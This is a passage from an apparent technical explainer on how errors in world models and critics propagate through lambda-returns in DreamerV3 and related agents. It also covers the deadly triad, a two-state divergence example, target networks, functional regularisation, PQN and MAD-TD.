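- R₁ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.81) = 0.729
- R₀ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.729) = 0.656

This is the correct value of square 5. When the model and the critic are both right, the one-step, two-step and three-step targets are equal, so the choice of λ makes no difference.

If the critic overvalues square 2 by 1, so that V is 1.9, then R₂ becomes 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 and R₁ becomes 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 1.71) = 1.134. If instead the critic is right but the model wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for the step from square 3 to square 2, then R₂ is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81. The table compares the results.

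| Target for | No error | Square 2 overvalued by 1 | False reward of 1 on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 3 (R₂) | 0.81 | 1.71 | 1.81 |
| Square 4 (R₁) | 0.729 | 1.134 | 1.179 |
| Square 5 (R₀) | 0.656 | 0.838 | 0.859 |

The two errors have almost the same effect on square 5, and a higher λ increases both effects. At λ = 0.95, R₀ would be 1.31 with the inflated value and 1.39 with the false reward. At λ = 0, neither error would reach square 5 in this round, but square 3 would get the full error, and later rounds would carry it back to square 5.

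After that, rollouts that start on square 2 correct its value, because they reach the charger in two steps and give square 2 a target of 0.9. The targets for the other squares then recover too. The false reward, by contrast, comes back every time a rollout crosses from square 3 to square 2. Even if the robot keeps walking straight to the charger, the values of squares 3, 4 and 5 climb to 1.81, 1.63 and 1.47 and stay there. The actor would also soon learn to step back and forth between squares 3 and 2 to collect the reward repeatedly.

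If the critic can fit every state separately and trains on all of them, it converges to the policy's value inside the model for any λ, and λ only changes how quickly it gets there. However, the critic doesn't train on edge-of-reach states. A neural network may also be unable to fit every state separately, in which case its values may even diverge.

More rollouts don't remove a repeated false reward either. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove this for Reinforce, the estimator that DreamerV3's actor uses. They also show that if each predicted reward is wrong by at most e, these errors add at most e/(1 − γ) to the error in a policy's return. Wrongly predicted states add a separate term. With γ = 0.997, a reward error of 0.01 per step could shift the return by about 3.3.

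### The weights in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, λ = 0.95 and 15 imagined steps. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the DreamerV3 paper, gives the prediction horizon as 16, the number of states that 15 steps connect.

The 15-step target gets a weight of 0.95¹⁴, or 0.49. The other 14 targets share the rest, from 0.05 for the one-step target down to 0.026 for the 14-step one. Discounting reduces the weight of the last value, V(s₁₅), slightly further:

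0.95¹⁴ × 0.997¹⁵ = 0.49 × 0.956 = 0.47

The critic's estimate for the state furthest from real experience therefore gets nearly half of the weight. The average number of steps before bootstrapping is 1 + λ + λ² + … + λ¹⁴ = 10.7.

If all the critic's values rise by 1, an n-step target rises by γⁿ, and R₀ rises by the weighted average of these amounts, 0.968. So if the critic's values are all 100 too high, R₀ is about 97 too high.

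Imagined rewards can correct the critic, but only slowly. Suppose the critic is repeatedly refitted, each time matching exactly a new set of targets calculated from its latest values. If the policy stays the same, the model is perfect and no episode ends, each refit shrinks an error that is the same in every state by about 3 per cent. Halving the error takes 22 refits, and reducing it to a tenth takes 72.

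The 3 per cent rate applies to states at the start of a rollout. Later states have fewer imagined steps ahead of them, so their targets depend even more on the critic. The target for s₁₄ covers a single step and retains 99.7 per cent of the error. Averaged over all 15 states, the error shrinks by about 2 per cent per refit. In real training it shrinks more slowly still, because each gradient update moves the critic only part of the way to its targets.

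An error fades most slowly when it is the same in every state. If only a few states have wrong values, the correct values around them speed up the correction, as happened with square 2. Episode endings also help, because when a rollout reaches one, its target ends with a predicted reward instead of a value. Errors should last longest in long tasks without endings, when the critic is wrong by a similar amount everywhere.

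DreamerV3's critic does little to limit how large such an error can get. The critic assigns probabilities to a set of possible returns, and V is their average. The possible returns are spaced exponentially and run up to e²⁰ − 1, or about 485 million. This spacing lets one configuration handle tasks with very different rewards, and Hafner and colleagues designed the loss so that the size of the updates doesn't depend on the size of the returns. But the wide range also lets V reach values that no policy could achieve.

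### What a higher or lower lambda changes

With λ = 0, the target is one predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state, while with λ = 1 it is the discounted sum of all 15 predicted rewards plus the discounted value of the last state. The table shows how three kinds of error affect R₀ in a single round, using DreamerV3's γ and horizon. The last column assumes each reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 and ignores variation in the critic's values.

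| λ | Average steps before bootstrapping | Rise if every value is 1 too high | Rise if every predicted reward is 1 too high | Standard deviation from random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.997 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.994 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 10.7 | 0.968 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.956 | 14.7 | 3.8 |

Moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1 makes the target about 15 times as sensitive to a constant error in the predicted rewards and almost four times as noisy. But it also makes a uniform error in the critic fade by 4.4 per cent per refit instead of 0.3 per cent, so halving the error takes 15 refits instead of 231. Even at λ = 1, the target still depends almost entirely on the critic, because the 15 imagined steps are few compared with the 333 that the discount factor covers.

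A higher λ also exposes the target to more compounding error, which the table does not show. The reward for the fifteenth step depends on a state the model reached by predicting from its own output 14 times, and with λ = 0.95 that reward still has a weight of 0.47.

Gupta and Lee prove that bootstrapping earlier reduces the variance of the target for a given state, and point out that it shifts reliance from the model to the critic without removing the error. The best balance depends on which of the two is more accurate, which can differ between states and change during training. (Gupta and Lee therefore adjust the length of the return to each rollout.)

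The best λ can also differ between learning algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) compares λ = 0.95 with λ = 1 in two offline agents that use diffusion world models. The lower value helped the agent based on the IQL algorithm but hurt the one based on TD3+BC, and the work kept the lambda-return only for the IQL agent. DreamerV3's 0.95 works well across many tasks, but no theory singles it out.

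### What the critic added to the first Dreamer

An agent could avoid the critic's errors by leaving the critic out and adding up only the imagined rewards. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues tested this in 2019 on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, which the agent saw only through camera images. They compared three ways of using a learned world model:

- **Dreamer** trained an actor and a critic on lambda-returns.
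- **Dreamer without a critic** trained the actor to maximise the sum of the imagined rewards up to the horizon.
- **PlaNet**, an earlier agent, had neither an actor nor a critic. It searched for a good sequence of actions in the model before each move.

They varied the horizon and measured each agent's final performance. With the critic, performance depended much less on the horizon and was good even when rollouts were short. At a horizon of 20 steps, Dreamer beat both alternatives on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four.

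Without a critic, the agents were shortsighted. Dreamer repeated each action for two steps of the environment, so its usual 15 imagined steps covered only 3 per cent of a 1,000-step episode. This is enough for walking, where a good step is rewarded at once. On Walker Walk, PlaNet scored 945 out of a possible 1,000 and Dreamer 962. But swinging up an acrobot requires many moves before any reward arrives, and PlaNet scored 3 on that task while Dreamer scored 365. On a version of Cartpole Swingup with sparse rewards, PlaNet scored below 1 and Dreamer 812. PlaNet learned the same kind of world model as Dreamer, so a better model can't explain these differences. But PlaNet also searches for actions instead of training an actor, so the version of Dreamer without a critic is the cleaner comparison.

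Unlike the VizDoom controller's imagined games, Dreamer's rollouts stop long before the end of the task, so leaving out the critic means valuing everything after the horizon at zero. The experiment shows that using Dreamer's learned values worked much better than using zero, but it didn't measure how accurate those values were.

The first Dreamer also relied on its critic less than DreamerV3 does. All three agents in the next table use λ = 0.95, and the last three columns follow from their settings.

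| Agent | γ | Horizon | Weight of the last value | Rise if every value is 1 too high | Refits to halve a uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Dreamer | 0.99 | 15 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 7 |
| IRIS | 0.995 | 20 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 11 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.997 | 15 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 22 |

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.997 makes a uniform error last about three times as long. In 2019, Hafner and colleagues found that the first Dreamer didn't need a target network, but DreamerV3 uses a slow critic to stabilise training. The higher discount factor may be one reason, although much else changed between the two agents.

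### How the actor uses the returns

DreamerV3's actor learns from the same lambda-returns. For each imagined state, the agent calculates the advantage, Aₜ = Rₜ − V(sₜ), which measures how much better the rollout went than the critic expected. Training then adjusts the actor to increase the sum over all imagined states of

Aₜ/max(1, S) × ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + η × entropy

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the actor gave to the action it took. The second term encourages exploration by rewarding entropy, which measures how random the actor's choices are. Its weight, η, is 0.0003.

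The scale S keeps the two terms in proportion across tasks. It is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of the returns in a batch, smoothed over time. If those percentiles stay at 10 and 60, S is 50 and an advantage of 5 becomes 0.1. When S is below 1, the agent divides by 1 instead. In a task with rare rewards, small differences between returns may be mostly noise from the networks, and dividing by an S of 0.02 would magnify them fiftyfold. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that this normalisation contributed more to performance than any other technique they examined, except those in the world model's training objective.

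The critic misleads the actor most when it overvalues some states more than others. If V(s₁₅) is 10 too high at the end of one rollout and V(s₀) is unchanged, R₀ and the advantage both rise by 4.7, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat the first action of that rollout. A uniform error, which the critic is slow to correct, misleads the actor much less. If every value is 1 too high, R₀ rises by 0.97 and V(s₀) by 1, so the advantage falls by 0.03 whichever action the actor takes.

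This changes when some actions end the episode. On square 1 of the corridor, stepping to the charger earns 1 and ends the episode, so the critic's error doesn't affect its return. But if every value is 1 too high, square 2 looks worth 1.9, and stepping back to it seems worth 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. The robot would then avoid the charger, even though the critic still ranks the squares correctly.

The critic's errors affect the actor differently across versions of Dreamer. The first Dreamer's actor learned by backpropagation through the rollout and the critic, so it followed the slope of the critic's estimates. DreamerV3's actor treats the return as a fixed number. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), DreamerV4 still trains its critic on lambda-returns with γ = 0.997, but its actor uses only the sign of the advantage, so an advantage of 100 counts no more than one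 of 0.1. This limits the influence of a single inflated value, but the actor still moves in the wrong direction if the error flips the sign.

### Real rewards from the replay buffer

The recorded sequences on which DreamerV3's critic also trains, at a weight of 0.3, supply rewards that don't come from the model.

The agent first imagines a rollout from each recorded state and calculates its lambda-return. It then goes back to the recorded sequence and calculates a second lambda-return, this time with the real rewards and with the imagined returns in place of the critic's values:

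yₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)Rₜ₊₁ + λyₜ₊₁]

In this formula, rₜ and cₜ come from the recording, and Rₜ₊₁ is the return of the rollout that starts from the next recorded state. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the documentation for a public implementation, describes the same idea more simply as a real reward followed by an imagined return from the next real state. The imagined return matters because an older version of the actor made the recording, while the rollout estimates what the current actor would achieve from that state.

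Suppose the model still predicts the false reward of 1 for the step from square 3 to square 2. Imagined rollouts give square 3 a target of 1.81. In the recording the robot took the same step and got nothing, so the replay target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is correct. If both kinds of training cover square 3 equally often, the critic settles on their weighted average:

(1 × 1.81 + 0.3 × 0.81)/1.3 = 1.58

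The recorded rewards remove 23 per cent of the error. A larger weight would remove more, but it would also give the older actor's behaviour more influence. With λ = 0.95 and a sequence of 64 states, the target for the first state uses about 19 recorded steps on average before switching to an imagined return. If the older actor played badly in those steps, the target will be too low for the current actor.

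Recorded sequences also help correct a uniform error in the critic. If every value is 1 too high, each imagined return is about 0.97 too high, and the second average discounts this error again. The target for the first state of a 64-state sequence is then about 0.92 too high, so each refit shrinks the error by 8 per cent instead of 3. The lower weight of the replay loss reduces this benefit.

The replay loss affects the actor only indirectly, because the actor doesn't train on the recorded sequences. A false reward from the world model still enters the actor's returns directly, so the replay loss can correct only the critic's values in those returns. The replay loss also can't correct errors in states the agent has never visited, because the buffer contains no rewards from them.

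## A two-state example of divergence, and what prevents it

If a critic can't fit each state's value separately, its errors can grow with every update, even with only two states, one weight and no rewards.

### One weight for two states

The example goes back to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (1996). State A always leads to state B. The critic represents A by the number 1 and B by the number 2, and estimates each state's value by multiplying its number by a single weight, w. So V(A) = w and V(B) = 2w. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is 0, which the critic can match exactly with w = 0.

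Suppose that w starts at 1 and the agent updates only A. The target for A is 0 + γ × 2w, and a gradient step of size α changes the weight to

w + α(2γw − w) = w[1 + α(2γ − 1)]

w shrinks towards 0 if γ is below 1/2 and grows without limit if γ is above 1/2. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.997, w grows by 9.9 per cent per update and reaches about 13,000 after 100 updates. Each update raises V(A), but it raises V(B) twice as much, so the target rises faster than V(A).

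A smaller step size only slows the growth of w. Fitting the target exactly each time speeds it up to a factor of 2γ, or 1.994, per fit. A better world model wouldn't help, since the agent already predicts the next state and the reward correctly. The actor doesn't cause the divergence either, because the example has no actions to choose from.

If the critic stored the two values separately in a table, V(B) would stay at 2 and V(A) would settle at 1.994. Both values would be wrong but finite, like those at the edge of reach in the long corridor. The error grows in the two-state example because the states share a weight.

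### The deadly triad

The growth needs three ingredients:

- **Function approximation.** A and B share a weight, so training on A changes B.
- **Bootstrapping.** The target for A contains the critic's own estimate for B.
- **Training on a distribution other than the policy's own.** An agent that followed its policy would pass through B as often as through A, and would update it too.

Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. In the example, removing any one of the three stops the growth. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved a general result about the third. A linear critic, which like this one multiplies fixed features by weights, converges if it trains on each state as often as the policy visits it in the long run. It can diverge if it trains on states from another distribution.

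Neural networks have no such guarantee. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that two of the three ingredients may be enough to cause instability. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, cite examples in which a nonlinear critic diverges even on the policy's own data.

Agents that learn in imagination always have the first ingredient and nearly always the second. DreamerV3 has the third only in part. The current actor chooses every imagined action, which removes one kind of mismatch. But the rollouts start from states that older versions of the actor visited, and they stop after 15 steps, so the critic may train too little on states the current policy reaches later. The critic also trains on recorded sequences, in which older versions of the actor chose the actions.

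*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that each ingredient can be present to a greater or lesser degree. An agent can bootstrap less, for example, by adding up more rewards before it uses its own value estimate. Suppose that B always leads back to itself. The n-step target for A is then γⁿ × 2w, and w stops growing once γⁿ is below 1/2. That takes 7 steps with γ = 0.9 but 231 steps with γ = 0.997. DreamerV3's lambda-return would give A a target of 1.94w, so w would still grow by 9.4 per cent per update, down from 9.9 per cent.

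### Updating B as well

Suppose the agent also trains on B, and each step from B ends the episode with probability ε and otherwise leads back to B. The target for B is γ(1 − ε) × 2w, which is smaller than 2w, so every update on B pulls w towards 0. Whether this outweighs the updates on A depends on how often the agent updates each state.

Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, worked out the balance. If the critic trains on both states equally often and fits its targets as well as it can, each refit multiplies w by γ(6 − 4ε)/5. With γ = 0.997, this is below 1 only if ε is at least 0.25. If episodes last longer than that, training on both states equally still diverges. In general, w converges if the share of updates that go to A is below

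[4 − 4γ(1 − ε)]/[3 + 2γ − 4γ(1 − ε)]

The table gives this limit for γ = 0.997. The last column shows how much of its time an agent would spend in A if it started every episode there.

| Chance that a step from B ends the episode | Largest safe share of updates on A | Share of time spent in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 1% |
| 0 | 1.2% | 0% |

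The agent's own share is always below the limit, as expected from the 1997 theorem. Other distributions are safe too, and Asadi, Sabach and colleagues note that some make learning faster. But the limit gets very low when episodes are long and γ is close to 1, as is often the case with DreamerV3.

Imagined rollouts supply some of the missing updates. In the last row, where B never ends, suppose that every rollout starts from A. A rollout of 15 steps trains the critic once on A and 14 times on B, so A gets 6.7 per cent of the updates. With one-step targets, that share is still large enough to make w grow. With DreamerV3's lambda-returns, w barely shrinks, and with 14 steps it would grow. These numbers don't give a safe horizon for other cases, because they depend on B's feature being exactly twice A's. But the example shows that training on the later states in a rollout can stabilise the value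 of the state it starts from.

### Copies that slow the growth

The usual remedy is a target network, a lagged copy of the critic that supplies the values for bootstrapping. DQN, the agent that learned to play Atari games from the screen, made the method popular. The target network's weight, θ, stays fixed between copies, so the critic trains towards a constant target of 2γθ. After enough updates, w reaches 2γθ, and the agent copies w into θ.

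In the two-state example with updates only on A, each copy therefore multiplies the weight by 2γ. If the agent copies every 100 updates, w doubles over that interval instead of growing 13,000-fold. It still grows without limit, as it would with any other interval.

Many agents instead update the copy a little at a time, as an exponential moving average (EMA) of w. If θ moves 2 per cent of the way towards w at every update, w grows by 1.5 per cent per update.

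Another option is to bootstrap from the current critic but add a penalty for moving away from the copy. DreamerV3's slow critic works roughly like this. With a pull of strength κ, the update on A becomes

w ← w + α[(2γ − 1)w − κ(w − θ)]

With κ = 1 and the same moving average, w grows by 3.5 per cent per update.

| Method (α = 0.1, γ = 0.997, updates only on A) | Growth of w per update | Updates until w doubles |
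|---|---|---|
| No copy | 9.9% | 7 |
| Pull towards an EMA copy, κ = 1 | 3.5% | 20 |
| EMA target network | 1.5% | 47 |
| Target network copied every 100 updates | 0.7% on average | 100 |
| Pull towards an EMA copy, κ = 10 | 0.2% | 322 |

No value of κ stops w from growing. The pull depends on the gap between the critic and its copy, and the copy follows the critic. When the two agree, the pull is zero, but the ordinary update still increases w. Slower growth can be useful, though, because it gives an agent that is still collecting data more time to reach B and train on it.

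A target network and a pull are closer relatives than they look. Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, rewrote the target network's update as an ordinary update plus a pull. In the two-state example the rewriting takes one line:

2γθ − w = (2γ − 1)w − 2γ(w − θ)

So the EMA target network is the same as a pull with κ = 2γ = 1.994, and it therefore slows the growth more than κ = 1 does. The discount factor and the features determine this strength, so the designer can't choose it.

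The target network's pull can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the critic describes B by −2 instead of 2, so V(B) = −2w. Ordinary updates on A now converge quickly, shrinking w by 30 per cent each time. But the target network's pull has a strength of −2γ, which pushes the critic away from its copy. If the agent copies every 10 updates, w still shrinks. If it copies every 11 updates or more, w flips sign at each copy and grows in magnitude. Piché and colleagues prove that a target network can make a stable critic diverge, and they found such cases in a similar two-state problem when they varied the features and the training distribution. Their alternative, functional regularisation, adds an explicit pull with its own κ that is always towards the copy.

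### What the convergence proofs assume

Several papers prove that target networks make learning converge, which seems to contradict the example. They all add conditions that the example fails.

*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves that a linear critic and its target network converge to the same weights under certain conditions. The target network must move much more slowly than the critic, and both learning rates must shrink to zero over time. Two projections keep the weights inside a large ball, and a ridge term pulls the critic's weights towards zero with strength η. The features must also be small enough. The result covers Q-learning with a policy that changes during training, which earlier proofs had mostly excluded.

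The ridge term pulls the weight towards zero, which can prevent divergence in the two-state example. Between copies, the critic settles at 2γθ/(1 + η) instead of 2γθ, so w shrinks from one copy to the next if η is above 2γ − 1, or 0.994. Unlike a pull towards a copy, this pull doesn't fade as the critic's weight approaches the copy's. It doesn't bias the values here because the correct weight is 0, but it does elsewhere. For a critic with a single state, a feature of 1 and a reward of 1 at every step, the correct value is 333, but the critic learns 77 with η = 0.01 and 1 with η = 0.994.

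Zhang and colleagues also tested their methods on Baird's counterexample, a standard test with seven states and no rewards. Its data cover all states equally, while the policy under evaluation heads for one state and stays there. The critic converged with a target network even without the ridge term or the projections, but diverged without a target network, even with mild ridge regularisation. A target network alone can't prevent divergence in the two-state example, and Zhang and colleagues leave open when it is enough.

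Fellows and colleagues give a more precise answer. They treat a target network copied every k updates as a mixture of two methods. With k = 1 it is ordinary bootstrapping. As k grows, it approaches complete refitting, in which the critic fits each set of targets as well as it can before the next copy. Their proof needs three things:

- The step size must not shrink to zero. With shrinking steps, a target network converges only where ordinary bootstrapping does, whatever k is.
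- Complete refitting must itself converge.
- The agent must make enough updates between copies, with a step size small enough for those updates to settle.

In the two-state example, complete refitting multiplies w by 1.994, so the second condition fails and no value of k prevents divergence. In Baird's counterexample, with a step size of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, Fellows and colleagues found that the critic converged when they copied it into the target network at intervals of 500 updates and above. It diverged at intervals of 1, 5 and 10, though more slowly at 5 and 10. Someone who tests only short intervals could therefore wrongly conclude that target networks don't work.

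The two-state example is an exception to their claim that a suitable regulariser can always satisfy the second condition without changing the values at which the critic settles. Any regulariser that vanishes when the critic and its copy agree leaves the ordinary upward push on w in place, so if training settles between copies, w is higher at each copy than at the last. Piché and colleagues prove a matching result for critics with one weight. If the agent makes enough updates between copies, training with a target network converges only when plain bootstrapping would too. Preventing divergence in the way that works for Baird's counterexample, which has eight weights, requires a critic with more than one weight.

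*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that target networks change "*which* method you are running, not where it converges". An agent that refreshes the target network only after training has settled is doing complete refitting, which can still diverge for linear critics on off-policy data. For its own setting, offline learning of rewards from behaviour, the note recommends giving up bootstrapping and instead minimising the squared difference between the two sides of the value equation. This works on the two-state example, where the critic minimises (2γw − w)² by adjusting V(B) as well as V(A), and w shrinks by about 10 per cent per update. When the next state is random, however, the squared difference also penalises the randomness, so the method needs a correction.

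For neural networks, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2023 analysis showing that the error in DQN's value estimates falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of transitions in the replay buffer. The main condition is that the network can represent the correct values exactly. The two-state critic can do that too, so this condition alone doesn't prevent divergence.

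The guarantee for functional regularisation is more modest. Piché and colleagues prove that if plain bootstrapping converges, it still converges with the regularisation added, provided κ is small enough and there are enough updates between copies. They also say that neither their method nor a target network avoids the deadly triad.

### Functional regularisation with neural networks

Asadi, Sabach and colleagues remark that values rarely diverge outside constructed examples, even with complicated networks. A milder failure, called soft divergence, is more common. The critic's values leave the range that any policy could achieve, but later come back.

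Piché and colleagues compared target networks with functional regularisation in Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid where they could calculate the correct values, which all lie between 0 and 1. The critic was a network with two hidden layers. They varied how often the agent acted at random while collecting data, because more random behaviour differs more from the policy the critic evaluates. With little randomness, target networks and functional regularisation did equally well. When at least half the actions were random, target networks did much worse.

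The target network's only setting was the number of updates between copies. When half the actions were random, copying every 10 updates gave a median error slightly above 1, a sign of soft divergence. Performance peaked at an interval of 100 updates, and with much longer intervals the agent learned too slowly. When 95 per cent of actions were random, no interval helped much. Functional regularisation with κ = 2.5 kept improving up to an interval of 500, because its two settings could compensate for each other.

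They replaced the target network with functional regularisation in three existing agents and tested them on six Atari games. Results for DQN and Double DQN were averaged over ten runs. DQN improved on all six games, for example from 7,321 to 10,118 on Q*bert. Double DQN, which corrects some overestimation, improved on four games but fell from 10,638 to 7,124 on Seaquest. Rainbow, a much more complex agent, improved on two games, got worse on one and stayed about the same on three. They tuned κ for the new loss but kept the original agents' standard settings, so some of the gain may come from tuning. The benefit was also smaller for agents that used more of the other stabilising techniques.

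### PQN: normalisation instead of a target network

A target network's values are out of date, so new information about rewards takes longer to spread. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) removed the target network and relied instead on layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network so that their average is 0 and their overall size is about the same for every state.

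The two-state example shows why this can help. Its trouble comes from B's feature being twice as large as A's. Suppose instead that the critic describes each state by a list of numbers, and that normalisation gives both lists a length of 1. Let c be their similarity, which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Each update on A then multiplies the gap between V(A) and its target by

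1 + α(γc − 1)

Since c can't exceed 1, the gap always shrinks. The 2 in the original formula has become a number no larger than 1.

With many states, updates can still combine to make learning unstable. Gallici and colleagues prove that in a wide enough normalised network, the remaining push towards instability is at most (γL/2)² per unit of weight, however much the training data differ from the policy's own. L measures how steep the network's last activation function is. With L = 1 and γ = 0.997, the bound is about 0.25. Pulling the last layer's weights towards zero slightly more strongly than this cancels the push, and learning converges without a target network or a replay buffer. The pull biases the values, as in the ridge example, so Gallici and colleagues advise using it sparingly.

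On Baird's counterexample, normalisation and a small pull together stabilised the critic. Most of the effect came from normalisation, and the pull alone made little difference. Normalisation was enough in all the paper's other experiments, which left the pull out. The agents that performed well therefore lacked the pull, which the proof requires.

Their agent, PQN, is Q-learning with a normalised network. It plays many copies of a game in parallel, trains on lambda-returns calculated with the current critic, and then discards the data. The main results are these:

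- **Atari, ten games.** PQN scored higher than PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from fresh data, and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5.
- **Atari, all 57 games.** PQN reached human level on 40. It matched Rainbow's median score after 100 million more frames, but Rainbow needs about three days of training per game, and PQN was about 50 times faster.
- **Craftax, an open-ended survival game.** After a billion steps, PQN with a recurrent network achieved 16 per cent of the maximum score and PPO 15.3.

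PQN also weakens the third ingredient of the triad, off-policy data, because its data come from a policy close to the current one. But fresh data were not essential, since PQN reached the same final performance when Gallici and colleagues gave it an ordinary replay buffer of a million transitions, though training took about six times as long. Removing layer normalisation clearly hurt performance on the ten Atari games. On those games, the best λ was 0.65, which performed far better than 0. This fits the idea that bootstrapping less also helps.

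PQN has no world model and no separate actor, so these results don't show that an agent like DreamerV3 could do without its slow critic. Training pushes an actor towards actions that the critic overrates, and normalisation doesn't correct values the critic has never trained on.

### MAD-TD: a little imagined data

*MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) addresses such untrained values directly. An agent that learns from a replay buffer bootstraps from Q(s′, a′), where s′ is a recorded state and a′ is the action the current actor would take there. If the recorded action is different, then, as in offline learning, the critic doesn't train on the pair (s′, a′). This pair corresponds to state B.

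The problem should get worse when the agent makes many updates for each real step, because the actor then changes a lot before new data arrive. To check this, they used TD3, which takes the lower of two critics' estimates, to train an agent to make a simulated dog walk. They held back 5 per cent of the transitions. At intervals they set the simulator to each held-back state, let the current actor choose the action, and compared the critic's value with a target based on the true outcome.

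The critic's error was higher on the held-back transitions than on the training data, and highest on the actor's own choices. Overestimation also grew as the number of updates per real step rose from 1 to 8 and 16, even though the agent had a second critic and a network designed to prevent divergence. New data kept the values from growing without bound, but the early overestimates took a long time to fade.

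MAD-TD replaces 5 per cent of each training batch with imagined transitions. For each one, the world model simulates a single step from a recorded state, using the current actor's action. This trains the critic on the state-action pairs from which it bootstraps. With this change, the extra error on the actor's actions and the early overestimation both disappeared.

Voelcker and colleagues then tested MAD-TD on the dog and humanoid tasks, the hardest in the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten runs per task. As the number of updates per real step rose, performance on the dog tasks stagnated or fell without imagined data, but improved or held steady with it. MAD-TD matched or outperformed both TD-MPC2 and BRO, a model-free agent built for many updates per step. BRO needed periodic network resets to perform reliably, but resets gave MAD-TD almost no benefit.

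When the imagined transitions used random actions instead of the actor's, performance fell to about the level without any imagined data, so more data alone was not enough. Performance also fell steadily as the world model was made smaller, so accuracy matters. But even a network with 64 hidden units helped somewhat, which shows that a rough correction can be better than none.

It is a little surprising that 5 per cent is enough, because in the two-state example with γ = 0.997, at least a fifth of the updates would have to go to B to prevent divergence, even if every episode ended there. But the example is built to be as unstable as possible, and MAD-TD's critic also has bounded features, which make it less prone to diverge.

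Using only a small share of imagined data also limits the damage that a faulty model can do. MBPO, whose critic trained on about 95 per cent imagined data, failed on several tasks from the same suite when its model predicted rewards close to zero. The comparison is imperfect because MAD-TD uses a different kind of model, but its critic trains on 19 real transitions for every imagined one, so such a fault would have had much less effect.

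## DreamerV3's slow critic: from target networks to a regulariser

DreamerV3 bootstraps its training targets from the current critic's values. It also keeps a lagged copy, known as the slow critic, but uses it only to limit how fast the current critic changes. A target network instead slows changes in the targets. As the two-state example showed, neither arrangement guarantees convergence.

### From DQN to DreamerV2

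The 2015 version of DQN replaces its target network with a copy of the current network at fixed intervals, so all its bootstrap values jump at once. DDPG, an actor-critic agent for continuous actions such as joint torques, avoids these jumps by moving its target network a small fraction of the way towards the current network after every update.

The first Dreamer had no target network. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which went back to DQN's method. DreamerV2 computes lambda-returns with a copy of the critic that it replaces every 100 gradient steps, and trains the critic on them with a squared error. The paper lists a discount factor of 0.999, compared with 0.99 for the first Dreamer, so errors in the critic fade more slowly.

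### DreamerV3's loss

DreamerV3's critic assigns probabilities to possible returns, so its loss for each imagined state is a sum of negative log-probabilities:

−ln p(Rₜ | sₜ) − κ ln p(V_slow(sₜ) | sₜ)

The first term is small when the critic gives high probability to the lambda-return Rₜ, and the second is small when the critic gives high probability to the slow critic's value for the same state. DreamerV3 sets κ to 1, so the two terms have equal weight.

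Hafner and colleagues give a formula only for the first term. They describe the second in words and list its weight among the settings. Morihira and colleagues, whose R2-Dreamer keeps DreamerV3's actor-critic learning, also give a formula only for the first term. Someone who implemented the critic from either formula alone would leave out the slow critic.

One round of training looks like this, without the additional loss on recorded sequences:

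```
draw recorded sequences from the replay buffer
update the world model on them
imagine 15 steps from each recorded state, using the current actor

for every imagined state s[t]:
    v[t]    = critic(s[t])
    slow[t] = slow_critic(s[t])

R[15] = v[15]
for t = 14 down to 0:
    R[t] = r[t] + γ · c[t] · ((1 − λ) · v[t+1] + λ · R[t+1])

treat R and slow as fixed numbers
update the actor, using (R[t] − v[t]) / max(1, S)
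update the critic to reduce the sum over t = 0 to 14 of
    −ln p(R[t] | s[t]) − 1.0 · ln p(slow[t] | s[t])

slow_critic weights = 0.98 · slow_critic weights + 0.02 · critic weights
```

This update order follows the documentation of PyTorch's implementation. Its optimiser can also update the world model, actor and critic jointly, as the current version of the original code does. In both cases, the slow critic is updated last.

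### How far the slow critic lags

After each update, the newest critic makes up 2 per cent of the slow critic, the one before it 1.96 per cent, and so on, with each share 0.98 times the last. A given critic's share halves after

ln 0.5 / ln 0.98 ≈ 34 updates

and the average age of the weights in the mixture is 0.98/0.02 = 49 updates.

DreamerV2's copy is between 0 and 99 updates old, or 49.5 on average, so the two agents' copies lag by almost the same amount. The main difference is in the spread. DreamerV2's copy is never more than 99 updates old, while about 13 per cent of DreamerV3's mixture is older than that. (These are ages of weights. A network with averaged weights doesn't output exactly the average of the old networks' values, although the two should be close if the weights change little over 49 updates.)

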